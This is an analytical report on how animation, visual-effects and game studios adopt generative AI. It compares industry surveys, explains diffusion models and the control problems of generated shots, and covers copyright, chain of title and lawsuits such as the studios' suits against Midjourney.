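| Animum, via Sostav | The same 100 | Themselves | "AI", with no published definition | Use in their work | 63% |
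| VAIA, via VGC | 101 game studio leaders | Their studios | Six kinds, including automation | Use in at least one of nine stages | 94% |
| GDC, January 2026 | Over 2,300 games professionals | Themselves | Generative AI | Use as part of the job | 36% |
| GDC, January 2026 | Games professionals | Their company or department | Generative AI | Any use | 52% |
| GDC, November 2026, via Lane | Over 2,600 games professionals | Themselves | Generative AI | Use at work | 40% |
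| Omdia, via Outlook Respawn | Game developers | Themselves | Generative AI | Use of the tools | 29% |
| Google Cloud, via KitGuru | 615 game developers | Developers | AI agents | Putting agents to use | 87% |
| Unity, via Wccftech | Developers who use Unity | Themselves | "AI" | Anything except "I do not use AI" | 95% |
| Japanese industry body, via Haddick | Game developers in Japan | Developers | "AI" | Mostly debugging, some assets | Over 85% |
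| ANIMA MUNDI, via Vlassis | 446 animation professionals and stakeholders | The European industry | Generative AI | No headline measure of use | More risk than opportunity |

### Differences that definitions can explain

VAIA's 94 percent drops close to Animum's 17 percent if only studios with higher depth scores count as users. If Vivrato had counted only studios whose leaders gave a score of 4 or more, the result would have been 48 percent. With a minimum score of 9, it would have been 7 percent, so a cut-off somewhere between the two would give roughly 17 percent. Nobody can say which score corresponds to "directly in production", because one leader's 6 may describe the same pipeline as another's 3. But the 101 interviews are consistent with a large majority of studios using some AI and a small minority using a lot.

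GDC's figures are also consistent with VAIA's, because GDC's count people and VAIA's count studios. About 7 percent of GDC's respondents generate assets with AI, while 60 percent of Vivrato's studios use AI in art, assets and animation. If 7 percent of the staff at every studio did this, independently of each other, a studio would need only 13 employees to have a 60 percent chance of including at least one who did.

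The same arithmetic makes it more likely that Animum's respondents interpreted production use narrowly, since someone at a large studio is almost certain to use AI for something. The leaders Vivrato surveyed were also better placed than ordinary staff to know what every department was doing, which may be one reason only 52 percent of GDC's respondents said their companies used AI.

Two of Animum's figures are close to GDC's. In the Animum survey, 15 percent of respondents worked under a complete ban on generative AI. GDC's January figure was 16 percent, according to *GDC 2026 generative AI game development data*, a compilation by the software vendor Ziva. ChatGPT use was 76 percent in Animum's results and 74 percent among generative AI users in GDC's, which supports the idea that Animum also asked only AI users about tools. The Gemini figures are much further apart, at 61 percent in Animum's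 survey and 37 percent in GDC's.

### Differences that definitions leave open

Animum and GDC both asked individuals about AI in their own work, but Animum found that 63 percent used it, while GDC found 36 percent and later 40. The difference in wording probably accounts for only a few points. Animum asked about AI in general, not just generative AI, so an artist who used only a denoiser could have said yes, but the tools its respondents named most often were ChatGPT and Gemini, which are generative. Chance can't explain the gap either, because the low end of Animum's interval, 53 percent, is well above 40.

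The mix of jobs doesn't explain the gap, because Animum's respondents came from studios, and GDC's figure for studio staff was only 30 percent. Even the business professionals in GDC's January sample, who were heavy users, reached 58 percent. Film artists may use AI more than game developers do, or large studios may offer better access to it. 林 reports that in GDC's November survey, 27 percent of developers at AAA studios felt encouraged or pressured to use generative AI, compared with 9 percent at independent ones. Animum's recruitment method is unknown and may have brought in too many AI users, which none of these surveys can rule out.

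Google's result is harder to explain. Agents are a narrower category than AI as a whole, and most of those now on sale run on generative models, so a question about agents should produce a lower figure than GDC's. Google's figure was more than twice as high. This may be partly because "agent" can have a broader meaning in games. Game developers have long used "AI" for the code that controls an enemy or a shopkeeper, and some could reasonably call such a character an agent. According to Game Industry Library, 34 percent of the developers in Google's poll used agents to make non-player characters more responsive. The choice of participants may account for the rest of the difference.

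Unity's 95 percent partly reflects the form of its question. People who read a list of tasks may remember a use they'd forget if asked only for a yes or no. That can't explain why 62 percent of Unity's respondents used AI for code when only about 17 percent of GDC's did. Unity's developers are more likely to write code than GDC's marketers and designers, but this would produce a 45-point difference only if Unity's sample included a great many programmers and they were very keen on AI.

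None of the other surveys has a figure comparable to Animum's for production use in large studios. They used criteria for AI use that were easier to meet or surveyed different people, and most left out film.

### Which barriers the surveys name

In Animum's survey, 57 percent of respondents cited law and intellectual property as concerns, and 55 percent cited lack of control over results. In Google's poll, 63 percent of developers were also worried about intellectual property and data ownership, and 35 percent about the privacy of players' data. Vlassis and colleagues found that intellectual property was a key priority for European animation professionals, along with authorship, pay and the use of copyrighted work to train AI.

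Developers can worry about agents and still use them, though. If 87 percent of the developers in Google's survey use agents and 63 percent worry about ownership, at least 50 percent do both. Their worry may have affected which material they gave to an agent or which product they bought, and knowing that would be useful to a cloud company that promises to protect its customers' data.

The barriers ranked differently in 2024, when the trade magazine Variety and the polling firm HarrisX, which both sell research, surveyed decision makers in the US media industry. A lack of skilled staff came first, at 31 percent, and 27 percent cited doubts about whether AI-made work could be copyrighted. The difference between that 27 percent and Animum's 57 percent doesn't show that legal fears grew, because the executives and artists answered different questions with different lists of options. A skills shortage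 isn't among the barriers in Sostav's coverage of the Animum survey, although such a finding would have helped Animum, a school that sells training.

Dislike of AI isn't among them either. In GDC's November survey, 55 percent thought that generative AI was harming the games industry. 林 reports that many people in the industry said their main reasons for pessimism were the recent mass layoffs, the flood of shoddy AI content on the online shop Steam, and the poor quality of generative projects. People with those views may refuse to use AI even if lawyers approve it and the tool follows instructions exactly.

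Heslinga, Chiesa and Loots (2025) studied four game developers for *The Adoption of Generative AI in Video Game Production* and found more practical obstacles to adoption, namely the quality of the output and its poor fit with the production process. Four studios are too few for percentages, but their experience suggests that technical limits matter more than Animum's figure of 10 percent might imply.

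## Which tasks go to AI, and why is control over the result a barrier?

Animum's respondents use AI mostly for technical chores and code. Sostav describes visual effects as the fastest-growing area for AI and character animation as one of the hardest. These tasks differ greatly in how much control they need, meaning how exactly the result must match what the director asked for, down to which hand a character holds a sword in. That difference explains much of where AI has spread.

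### Scripts, effects and performances

Suppose a studio's computers render a 120-frame shot overnight and three frames fail. An artist asks a chatbot for a script that finds the missing frames and renders them again. The artist can test it in a minute by deleting a frame. If the script also re-renders frames that were fine, someone can correct one line and leave the rest alone. The director has no opinion about the script, and the audience never sees it. In Vivrato's interviews, code also ranked first among game studios' uses of AI.

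Much effects work has a right answer too. In rotoscoping, the actor's outline is already in the footage, so an artist can see at once whether the software has found it. With CopyCat, a tool in the compositing program Nuke, the artist cuts the actor out of a few frames by hand, and the tool trains on those and does the rest. If it misses an ear in one frame, the artist repaints the ear. One artist told Narayan and colleagues that AI gets rotoscoping "about 75 percent of the way there".

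Narayan and colleagues interviewed 15 effects artists with credits on Hollywood blockbusters and analysed 26 news articles, all from the first half of 2025. Managers quoted in the press were confident about automatic rotoscoping, but the junior artists who do the rotoscoping had seen little of it. "I'm still just doing roto," one said. AI may be spreading faster in effects than elsewhere while most people in effects still don't use it.

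Other effects have many acceptable versions. The articles in the study mention AI that adds smoke, breaking glass or reflections to existing scenes. A director may want thicker smoke but rarely needs it to curl in a particular way. Early tests don't need an exact result either. A supervisor told the researchers that AI helped to work out whether a shot needed a full 3D rebuild or only flat layers in a compositing program, which meant fewer false starts. The same supervisor had also seen AI images win approval for a concept, and artists then had to rebuild everything properly in 3D.

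A character's performance leaves much less room for error. If a general hears at dinner that her son has died and tries not to show it, an animator has to choose the frame on which her eyes drop, how long she holds her breath and whether she looks at the messenger. In VFX Voice's *Putting the AI in the Animation Industry*, Tim Webber of Framestore attributes great animation to the subtleties, mannerisms and idiosyncrasies that an animator brings to a character. Thousands of versions of the general's reaction would look like a real person moving, but the director might accept only a few.

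### How a model turns noise into frames

Most image and video generators are diffusion models. Researchers train one by adding noise to pictures and having a neural network learn to estimate what they added. They take a clip from the training data, *x*₀, and mix it with random noise, ε:

*x*ₜ = √ᾱₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ sets the mixture of clip and noise. When it is near 1, the clip is almost clean. At 0.5 the clip and the noise have equal weight, and near 0 almost nothing of the clip remains. The network receives the noisy clip, the noise level and a caption, and it estimates the noise, ε. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the real noise.

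To generate a clip, the program runs this in reverse, starting with noise that has no clip underneath. For the prompt "a general at a table hears bad news and turns to the window", it works like this:

1. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that will steer the later steps.
2. The program fills a block with random numbers. A single number, the *seed*, determines all of them, so the same seed always gives the same noise.
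3. The network estimates the noise in the block twice, once with the prompt and once without. The program exaggerates the difference: ε̂ = ε(without) + *w* · (ε(with) − ε(without)). A larger *w* makes the clip follow the prompt more closely, but too large a value makes it look harsh and unnatural.
4. The program removes part of the estimated noise and returns to step 3, often 20 to 50 times. The early rounds settle the layout and the large movements, and the later ones settle details such as skin and cloth.
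5. A decoder converts the finished block into frames.

Many recent models estimate a direction from noise to clip instead of the noise itself, and some need only a few rounds, but the loop is the same.

The block is much smaller than the clip it will become. Engineers call it *latent space*, and an artist in the study by Narayan and colleagues described it as "a compressed description of an image rather than the image itself". The first versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, compressed a 512 by 512 pixel picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. Video models also compress time. In Wan 2.1, an open model from Alibaba, one cell of the block covers 8 by 8 pixels across four frames.

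The block has no separate entry for the general, her hand or the table. In each round, the network relates the parts of the block to one another. These links make the shadow under the hand match the hand, but through them a change in one place can also spread to others. The prompt also leaves most of the picture unspecified. It doesn't mention the hand, so the hand's position depends on the noise and on what was common in the training data.

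### One note from the director

Suppose the general's right hand rises from the table at frame 40 and comes down at frame 70 in the first version of the shot. The director likes everything else and says, "Same shot, but the hand stays on the table."

In a conventional 3D scene, the general, the table, the lamps and the camera are separate objects. The general has a *rig*, a skeleton with handles that an animator can move. The software stores the position of each handle at certain frames, called *keyframes*, and calculates the frames in between. The animator deletes the keyframes that raise the general's hand and pins the hand to the table.

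The rest of the arm now has to fit a hand that doesn't move, and the rig can calculate how. If the upper arm has length *a*, the forearm length *b*, and the distance from shoulder to wrist is *d*, then the angle θ at the elbow follows from the law of cosines:

cos θ = (*a*² + *b*² − *d*²) / 2*ab*

With an upper arm of 30 centimetres, a forearm of 25 and a distance of 40, the elbow bends to about 93 degrees. If the general leans back until the distance is 50, the hand stays where it is and the elbow opens to about 131 degrees. Beyond 55 centimetres the arm is too short, and the animator has to make her lean back less. So the note can affect her posture as well as her hand, but the animator knows this in advance and can choose what to give up.

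The computer then recalculates the sleeve and the shadow and renders the general again, with the camera, the room and the timing of her eyes exactly as the director approved them. This may take a day or more, and the artists needed weeks to build the character.

A clip takes minutes to generate, but it has no control for moving the hand. The team could add "her right hand rests on the table throughout" to the prompt and run the model again. A new seed would produce a different clip. Reusing the old seed might keep the layout similar, but the changed prompt affects every round of the loop, so the face, the sleeve and the speed of the turn can all change.

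Inpainting is more precise. The artist marks the area around the hand in every frame, and the model generates only that area, filling in whatever the raised hand used to cover. The shoulder lies outside the marked area and still moves as if the arm were rising, so the artist has to mark the shoulder too, and perhaps the collar.

| Part of the shot | 3D scene | New prompt, new clip | Inpainting around the hand |
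|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | Stays exactly where the animator pins it | Probably stays on the table | Newly generated, probably on the table |
| Elbow and shoulder | The rig recalculates them | New | Old, and may no longer fit |
| Sleeve and shadow | The computer recalculates them | New | Old outside the marked area |
| Face and timing | Unchanged | New | Unchanged |
| Camera and room | Unchanged | New, perhaps similar | Unchanged outside the marked area |

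Newer video models, such as Runway's Aleph (released in July 2025), can also edit an existing clip from a written request. Editing suits this kind of note much better than starting again. But the model regenerates the whole picture, so someone has to check that the general's expression hasn't changed, and a compositor may have to put the approved pixels back around the hand.

The team could instead film someone at a table or pose a rough 3D figure, extract the skeleton's movement and use it to guide the generation. This fixes the hand quite reliably, but a person then has to act or animate the movement, and the model only supplies the appearance.

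Narayan and colleagues emphasise a different requirement, determinism, which means that the same inputs must always produce the same output. Diffusion models can largely meet it. With the same model, seed, settings and software, a computer will reproduce a clip almost exactly, although an online service may replace its model between versions of a shot. But reproducing a clip isn't enough for a director who wants to change one thing and keep the rest.

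### Why characters are harder than creatures' smoke

An animator can make very small changes because a rig controls each part of the performance separately. If the director wants the general to look at the messenger for half a second longer, the animator can move the keyframes for her eyes by 12 frames, at the usual 24 frames per second, without changing her breathing. A prompt can ask for "a longer look", but it can't reliably make the model add exactly 12 frames and leave her breathing unchanged.

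Directors' notes are also often vague. One artist in the study by Narayan and colleagues gave the example "Make it cooler but warmer" and said that interpreting such notes was half the job. Another said that generative tools don't understand notes. Language models have weakened that objection, since a chatbot can turn "cooler but warmer" into three sensible suggestions about the light. For the short film *Candela*, a team at the AI company Magnific ran the whole production through Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which it had connected to Magnific's image and video tools. According to *Inside the Candela workflow*, a promotional page by Magnific, the team directed the film one stage at a time. But a chatbot still has to pass its suggestion to a video model, which may change the actor's face as well as the light.

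Weight is also hard to control. Flick's *Echoes of the Sun*, production notes on an AI short from 2026, describes a warrior carrying a limp boy. Unless the prompt spelled out how a limp body behaves, the model made the boy bounce or go rigid. In a 3D scene, an animator could loosen his neck without changing his legs.

Games need the rig itself because when a player presses a button, the engine has to blend the character's run into a jump from whatever position the legs are in. A video of a jump won't work because it shows the character from one side and has no joints for the engine to move. However, some software can estimate a skeleton from ordinary video of an actor's performance and transfer the movement to a rig. Animators can correct the result by hand, so this kind of AI fits their work fairly well.

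Some artists have divided the work in a similar way. In *We are virtual mammals*, an interview on the website of the animation festival Animac, an artist describes feeding drawings into Stable Diffusion without prompts. This method, image-to-image generation, adds some noise to a drawing and starts the denoising loop from there, so the outlines largely survive. The artist drew each mushroom three times by hand to make it vibrate, used AI to give it a jelly-like texture and then animated it in After Effects, a standard program for moving graphics. The AI added surface and volume, while the artist kept control of the movement. The artist describes the process as quite labour-intensive.

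### Layers, colour and resolution

A compositor normally receives the general, her shadow, the table and the reflections as separate layers. If the director wants a darker table, the compositor can darken that layer alone. Generative tools "bake everything together", as one artist told Narayan and colleagues, and return a single flat picture.

Software can cut that picture up afterwards. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Layered, released in December 2025, splits a still image into transparent layers and fills in what was hidden behind each one, which solves part of the problem for stills. Light is harder to separate. The glow of a lamp on the general's cheek is part of the cheek's colour, so it remains when someone removes the lamp layer.

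Film pipelines also store more information about colour than most generated video contains. Effects houses use EXR, a file format that can store values far brighter than the white on a screen. In its common 16-bit form, it has about 1,000 levels for each doubling of brightness, while an 8-bit video has 256 levels in total for each colour. If the window behind the general is 12 times as bright as white and the director asks for the whole shot to be eight times darker, the window in the EXR file falls to 1.5 times white and still glows. The 8-bit file had already cut the window off at white, so there it falls to about 0.13 times white and looks flat grey.

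The same loss affects measurements that artists feed into a model. An effects file can record how far every pixel is from the camera. If an artist reduces the distances in a scene 100 metres deep to 256 equal levels, each level covers about 39 centimetres, and the file no longer shows whether the general's hand is on the table or just above it. In the study by Narayan and colleagues, an artist who worked with ComfyUI described this as a trade in which "you lose physical accuracy, but gain creative control".

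She also found that the models worked best at low resolutions such as 720p (1280 by 720 pixels). A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels. In a model that compares every part of the block with every other part, nine times as many parts mean 81 times as many comparisons. Studios can generate a low-resolution clip and enlarge it with AI, but the enlarging model has to generate skin pores and threads that the original lacked, and these may flicker from one frame to the next.

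These limits date from early 2025, and toolmakers have since removed some of them. Luma AI's Ray3, a video model from September 2025, can export 16-bit EXR files, so a generated shot no longer has to enter the pipeline as compressed 8-bit video. The file format was a simple reason to keep generated footage out of finished films, and that reason is disappearing. However, a better file format doesn't help an artist change details such as the position of the general's hand.

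### The same face in the next shot

The general has to look like the same person in every shot of a scene. An artist who tried generative face replacement told Narayan and colleagues that the model made "a different version of the character's face" from shot to shot, despite great efforts to constrain it. Others saw changes in highlights and film grain. This problem hardly arises in a 3D production, because every shot loads the same 3D model of the general from the database.

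Current video models remove the noise from all the frames of a clip together, so a face can stay quite steady within one clip. The next clip starts from new noise, and the model keeps no record of the general from the previous one. The team has to supply her appearance again each time, with reference pictures or a model already trained on it. Narayan and colleagues attribute the drift to models processing images independently, which is true of image generators but not of how these video models process frames within a clip.

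Google tried the second method on *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, an animated short by the former Pixar artist Connie He. No Film School's *Exploring the Hybrid AI and Animation Workflow Behind This Standout Short* reports that she combined traditional animation with custom video models. The heroine, Ada, has a puff of hair and a messy bun that must always show in her outline and never cover her face. A solid 3D sculpture can't meet both requirements from every angle. The team fine-tuned Google's image model Imagen and its video model Veo by training them further on pictures of Ada and paintings for the film. According to Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’*, Veo then adapted the shapes smoothly as her head turned.

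Here a generative model did something awkward for an ordinary rig while keeping a character design consistent. But Google chose the examples, and it sells Veo. The team also included researchers who could retrain the models, which few productions have. Even then, prompts weren't enough for precise direction, a problem Google describes under the heading "Show, don't type".

Props remain a weak point. The heroine of *Echoes of the Sun* always carries her sword in her right hand, and Flick says the makers had to generate the shot again each time the sword appeared in her left.

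### What ComfyUI adds

ComfyUI, which Animum's respondents often use to generate images, is a free program that shows the steps as a graph. Each box, or *node*, does one job, and lines carry its result to the next. In a simple graph, one node loads the model, another encodes the prompt, a third makes the noise, a fourth runs the loop that removes it, and the last two decode and save the picture. An effects artist in the study by Narayan and colleagues found this familiar because it "feels a bit like Nuke", which also connects operations in a graph.

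On a typical website with a text box, the provider has made most of these choices already. In ComfyUI, the artist can change one of them and keep the others. For the shot of the general, an artist could add:

- a skeleton or depth map from a rough 3D scene, to fix her pose and the camera
- a small add-on to the model, trained on pictures of her, to keep her face the same
- a mask, so that only the area around her arm changes
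- a fixed seed, so that a colleague who opens the saved graph gets the same result.

With all four, the team could probably carry out the director's note, but it would also need a 3D scene, reference pictures and an artist who knew how to combine them. ComfyUI gives more control largely because it lets people put more of their own work into the process.

ComfyUI also helps with confidentiality because it can run on a workstation with no internet connection, which keeps images inside the studio. An online generator runs on its provider's servers, so the studio has to upload its images. A single frame of an unreleased film may reveal a costume or a death, and once the studio has uploaded it, the studio depends on the provider's promises about storage, staff access and model training. One artist interviewed by Narayan and colleagues called it "a hard rule" that no proprietary material goes into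 public models.

Installing ComfyUI doesn't guarantee this protection. Some of its nodes send pictures to online services, and outside developers write many of the add-ons, so a studio has to check what each one does. Running everything locally also restricts the studio to models it can download, which rules out Veo, for example, because it runs on Google's servers. Running a workflow locally doesn't separate a flat picture into layers or turn it into a rig. It also can't show what the model was trained on, which matters to a studio's lawyers.

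### Don Quixote as a test

In September 2026, Contanimation, a small Madrid studio, released *La triste figura* ("The Sorrowful Figure"), an 11-minute animated version of Don Quixote's attack on the windmills. González (2026) names Magnific as its producer in *Don Quijote cabalga de nuevo a lomos de la inteligencia artificial*. Three people from the studio and seven collaborators made it in only twelve weeks, from storyboard to delivery, according to Reason Why's *Este corto sobre Don Quijote se ha creado con Magnific* (2026).

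The team began with a storyboard that Víctor Ponce drew by hand, and with model sheets that fixed the characters' clothes, proportions and expressions. It then wrote prompts, mostly in Spanish, and generated most of the video with the model Seedance 2.5. *Magnific Originals debuta en la animación generativa con IA* (Galán, 2026) reports about 1,200 generations for the 120 shots in the finished film.

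That makes ten generations for each shot, and the shots last 5.5 seconds on average. Capes appeared on the wrong side, swords appeared twice and the windmills' sails lost their shape as they turned. Galán writes that such faults forced the team to discard and retry hundreds of takes. A recent model produced these faults in 2026, and they resemble what effects artists described in early 2025. Some of the other rejected takes may have been usable, since directors like to have a choice and live-action crews also film many takes they never use.

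The number of attempts per shot can vary widely around an average of ten. If every attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success, about 15 of the 120 shots would need more than 20 attempts, and nobody could tell beforehand which ones. That would make it difficult for a producer to promise a delivery date.

The number of attempts also rises steeply with the number of requirements. Suppose a shot has five requirements (the cape, the sword, the sails, the expression and the timing) and each attempt meets each one 63 percent of the time, independently of the others. About one attempt in ten will get all five right, as in the film. With ten requirements, only about one in 100 will get them all right. If the team could keep what was already right and redo each remaining requirement separately, ten requirements would take only about 16 small attempts on average. These numbers are only illustrative,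 because real faults aren't independent, but they show why separate layers and rigs become more valuable as a director gets more particular.

The team rejected AI voices altogether. Galán says the synthetic voices had trouble with the drama and Cervantes's vocabulary, so the actors Arturo Liberos and Juan Rabadán played Don Quixote and Sancho Panza. The composer, Carlos Bonito, combined traditional composition with AI production.

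Contanimation describes the division of work on its website: "AI executes. It does not direct." The two directors choose every take and cut, and the studio says that editing takes longer than anyone expects. Contanimation sells AI film production and Magnific sells the tools, so both gain from a story in which AI is powerful but still needs talented people, and had less reason to volunteer the failures. *Two animators reveal the roles, risks and limits of making Don Quixote* (Dean, 2026) also reports that the work exposed serious creative limits.

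The film was an easier test than a studio shot in at least two ways. Its makers had no filmed footage to match, whereas an effects house has to fit its creature to a real street and a real actor. The directors could also decide for themselves to keep a result that was unexpected but good, which an effects house would have to ask its client about.

Other filmmakers with access to the same company's tools used them less. Next Lab Generation, a programme in which filmmakers pitch animation projects, required its 2026 finalists to use both Magnific and Quill, a program for drawing and animating by hand in virtual reality. Cartoon Brew's *Next Lab Generation Required Filmmakers To Use Quill And Magnific* reports that most finalists embraced virtual reality and dropped the AI. Lack of control may have been one reason, but filmmakers can also reject AI on principle or prefer to draw.

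## Why do professionals name intellectual property and law most often?

In Animum's survey, 57 percent of respondents named intellectual property and legislation as a barrier. That answer covers two problems. A studio may not own what a model generates, so others could copy it freely. A studio may also be sued because the generated material looks like someone else's work. Solving one problem often doesn't solve the other. For example, if a generated creature resembles nothing else, nobody has grounds to sue over its looks, but the studio may still not own it.

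### Who owns a generated image

In the United States, copyright protects only what a human being has authored. The US Copyright Office applied that rule to AI in a January 2025 report. Loeb & Loeb's *AI in Content Creation* (2026), an article by a law firm that advises entertainment companies, describes the Office's position as a scale that runs from work made with AI as an aid, in which the user keeps the copyright, to material generated entirely by AI, in which nobody has a copyright. In the Office's view, prompts alone give users too little control to make them authors, and revising the prompts repeatedly only produces another chance result.

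Someone who only types a prompt contributes an idea, and copyright doesn't protect ideas. This reasoning depends on the same lack of control that frustrates directors.

An artist can still gain a copyright by creatively selecting or arranging generated pictures, or by changing them substantially enough. The Office also recognises copyright in a drawing that an artist feeds into a model, as far as the drawing is still visible in the output. The artist who ran hand-drawn mushrooms through Stable Diffusion would therefore probably hold copyright in the outlines but not in the jelly-like texture.

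Two decisions by the US Copyright Office show roughly which AI-assisted works can be registered. In 2023 it refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture Jason Allen had made with at least 624 Midjourney prompts, after Allen declined to exclude the generated parts from his claim. In January 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, which Kent Keirsey of the AI company Invoke had made with about 35 inpainting edits. That registration covers Keirsey's selection and arrangement of the generated pieces, but not the pieces themselves.

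In a more extreme case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with a machine as its only author. The Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025 because the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026. The appeals court didn't decide how much a person has to contribute, because Thaler had waived the argument that the picture had a human author. Allen's suit against the Office, filed in Colorado in 2024, raises that question more directly.

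The consequences for a film studio are fairly narrow. According to the Office's report, a film with AI-generated effects or background art can still be copyrighted as a whole, even if the effects and art can't be copyrighted on their own. A pirate who uploads the film infringes the copyright in the script, photography and editing, but a rival who takes only an AI-generated creature and puts it in a different film may infringe nothing.

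British law offers more protection for computer-generated work, at least on paper, which matters to an industry with many effects houses in London. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, if a computer generates an artistic work without a human author, the legal author is the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating it. The copyright lasts 50 years.

It is less clear who that person is. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), about an arcade pool game, the High Court held that the author of the pictures on the screen was the programmer who had designed the game's images and rules, not the player whose shots determined which pictures appeared. An artist who writes a prompt might resemble the programmer, who planned the result, or the player, who only triggered it. If a court treated the artist like the player, the rights might go to the company that built the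 model. Lawyers also disagree about whether a picture with no human author can be original, as the Act requires. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on whether to abolish the rule.

Each country applies its own law to copying within its borders. A London effects house could therefore own the rights to a creature in Britain but be unable to stop a toy maker from copying it in the United States.

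### Why a gap in the chain of title is a problem

A film's chain of title is the set of documents showing that its producer owns or has licensed every part of it. The chain is short for a hand-made creature. The effects house employs the artist, so it owns the design from the start. It assigns the design to the production company, which licenses the finished film to a distributor. At each step the seller promises that it has the rights it is selling, and it cannot sell a right that never existed.

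Distributors and merchandise companies pay for exclusivity. A company that buys the right to sell lunch boxes showing the film's creature wants to be the only one selling them. If copyright doesn't protect the creature's look, the producer has less to offer. Trademark law may protect the film's name and some uses of the creature as a brand, but not the design in general.

Insurers worry more about claims from people outside the production. Distributors usually won't accept a film without errors and omissions insurance, which pays if someone claims that the film copied their work or defamed them. Before issuing a policy, an insurer typically wants to know that everyone who contributed has signed over their rights. An artist who drew a creature can say what they looked at, but nobody can fully trace what influenced a creature generated by a model, so the insurer may charge more or exclude it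 from the policy.

Luminate's *Why Gen AI in Content Production Poses Legal Risks to Studios* (2025) treats the chain of title as the main obstacle to using generated material in finished work. It quotes Scott Mann, co-chief executive of Flawless, who says studios can generate output but "can't sell that to anyone" without a clear chain of title and all the required licences. Mann compares this to using music in a TV show without clearing it.

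The comparison is only partly right, because using a song without permission copies that song, while using a generated creature doesn't necessarily copy any particular picture the model was trained on. No general rule of US copyright law requires permission from everyone whose work was in the training data. Mann describes what cautious buyers demand, which can be stricter than the law. Flawless also sells AI tools for altering filmed performances, so it gains if studios insist on consent and a clean chain. But if a buyer's lawyers reject a film because they are too careful, the producer still loses the sale.

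Writers raised the same issue early. Reed Smith's *AI in the entertainment and media sector part 1* reports that the Writers Guild of America, the American screenwriters' union, wanted its members to be free to use AI but held that AI-generated material did not belong in a work's chain of title.

### Claims over training and claims over outputs

Who can sue depends on which copying they object to. A training claim concerns the copies a developer made to build its model, long before a studio used it. An output claim concerns a picture the model produced that looks too much like a protected work. Both can arise from the same product, but they usually put different companies at risk.

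Developers defend training as *fair use*, an exception in US law that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the original's market. The results so far conflict. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarised the main rulings in July:

- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training a language model on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The parties settled.
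- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge thought such training would usually not be fair use but ruled for Meta because the authors' lawyers had argued their case poorly.
- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the court found no fair use.

The last case produced the first appellate decision. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that on 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross, which had used summaries from Thomson Reuters' legal database Westlaw to develop its own search tool. The court called it an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

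Advocates disagree about what this means for image and video models. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance contends in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court damaged fair use and misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

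The ruling probably has limited force against a video generator. Ross's tool found court decisions and generated nothing, and the ruling doesn't bind courts in California, where the film studios are suing. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026*, written before the appeal, described judges as moving towards agreement that training a general-purpose model is "highly transformative", which favours developers. But Ross lost partly because it competed with the company whose material it used, and that argument could also hurt a developer that sells generated pictures to people who would otherwise license existing ones. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) identifies the central issue in the pending cases as whether generative models help people create new expression or replace the works they were trained on.

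A studio that only uses a model is unlikely to be sued over how the model was trained, but a court could order the developer to withdraw it. A film can take two years to make, so the artists might lose their tool halfway through. A studio that fine-tunes a model on other people's pictures does some of the training itself, so it could also be sued.

The owner of a character can sue a studio directly over a model's output. To win, the owner has to show that the defendant copied protected expression. There are usually no witnesses to the copying, so courts infer it from the defendant's access to the original and substantial similarity between the two works. An artist who had never seen the original can argue that they created the design independently, but that defence is weaker if they used a model trained on thousands of pictures of the original. The artist's lack of intent wouldn't help much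 either, since copyright infringement doesn't require it.

A single copied design can stop a film. In 1996 a federal judge in New York ordered Universal to stop showing *12 Monkeys*, which was already in cinemas, because a chair and the room around it copied a drawing by the architect Lebbeus Woods. The parties settled, and the film continued its run. The case did not involve AI, but it shows why lawyers worry about concept art. A game publisher could replace a copied design with an update, but it would still owe damages for the copies it had sold, and a game may stay on sale for a decade.

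### The studios' suits against Midjourney

The largest test of output claims comes from the film studios. In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney for direct and secondary infringement. Warner Bros. sued three months later, and the federal court in Los Angeles combined the cases. According to Сизов (2026) in *Midjourney*, the studios pointed to pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Bart Simpson. Midjourney replied that fair use covers its training.

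The studios also complain about training. But Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) describes the emphasis on pictures and video as new, since most earlier suits challenged the training of language models. The studios brought a similar case against MiniMax, a Chinese maker of video models. Outputs are easier to show a jury than datasets because anyone can compare a generated Darth Vader with the real one.

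After the suit began, Midjourney added video generation. In the *Disney v. Midjourney Joint Rule 26f Report* (2025), which states both sides' positions, the studios complained that Midjourney now animated its images of their characters. The case therefore covers the kind of material that effects houses would want to generate.

The studios have two main theories of why Midjourney is liable. The first is direct infringement, in which Midjourney itself makes and displays the copies. The second is secondary infringement, in which subscribers make the copies and Midjourney would be responsible because it encourages the copying (contributory liability) or because it could control the copying and profits from it (vicarious liability).

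The secondary theory requires that somebody else infringed directly, in this case the person who wrote the prompt. If a court accepts it, a studio's own effects artist whose prompt produces another company's character could be in the same legal position as Midjourney's subscribers, and the artist's employer would normally be liable.

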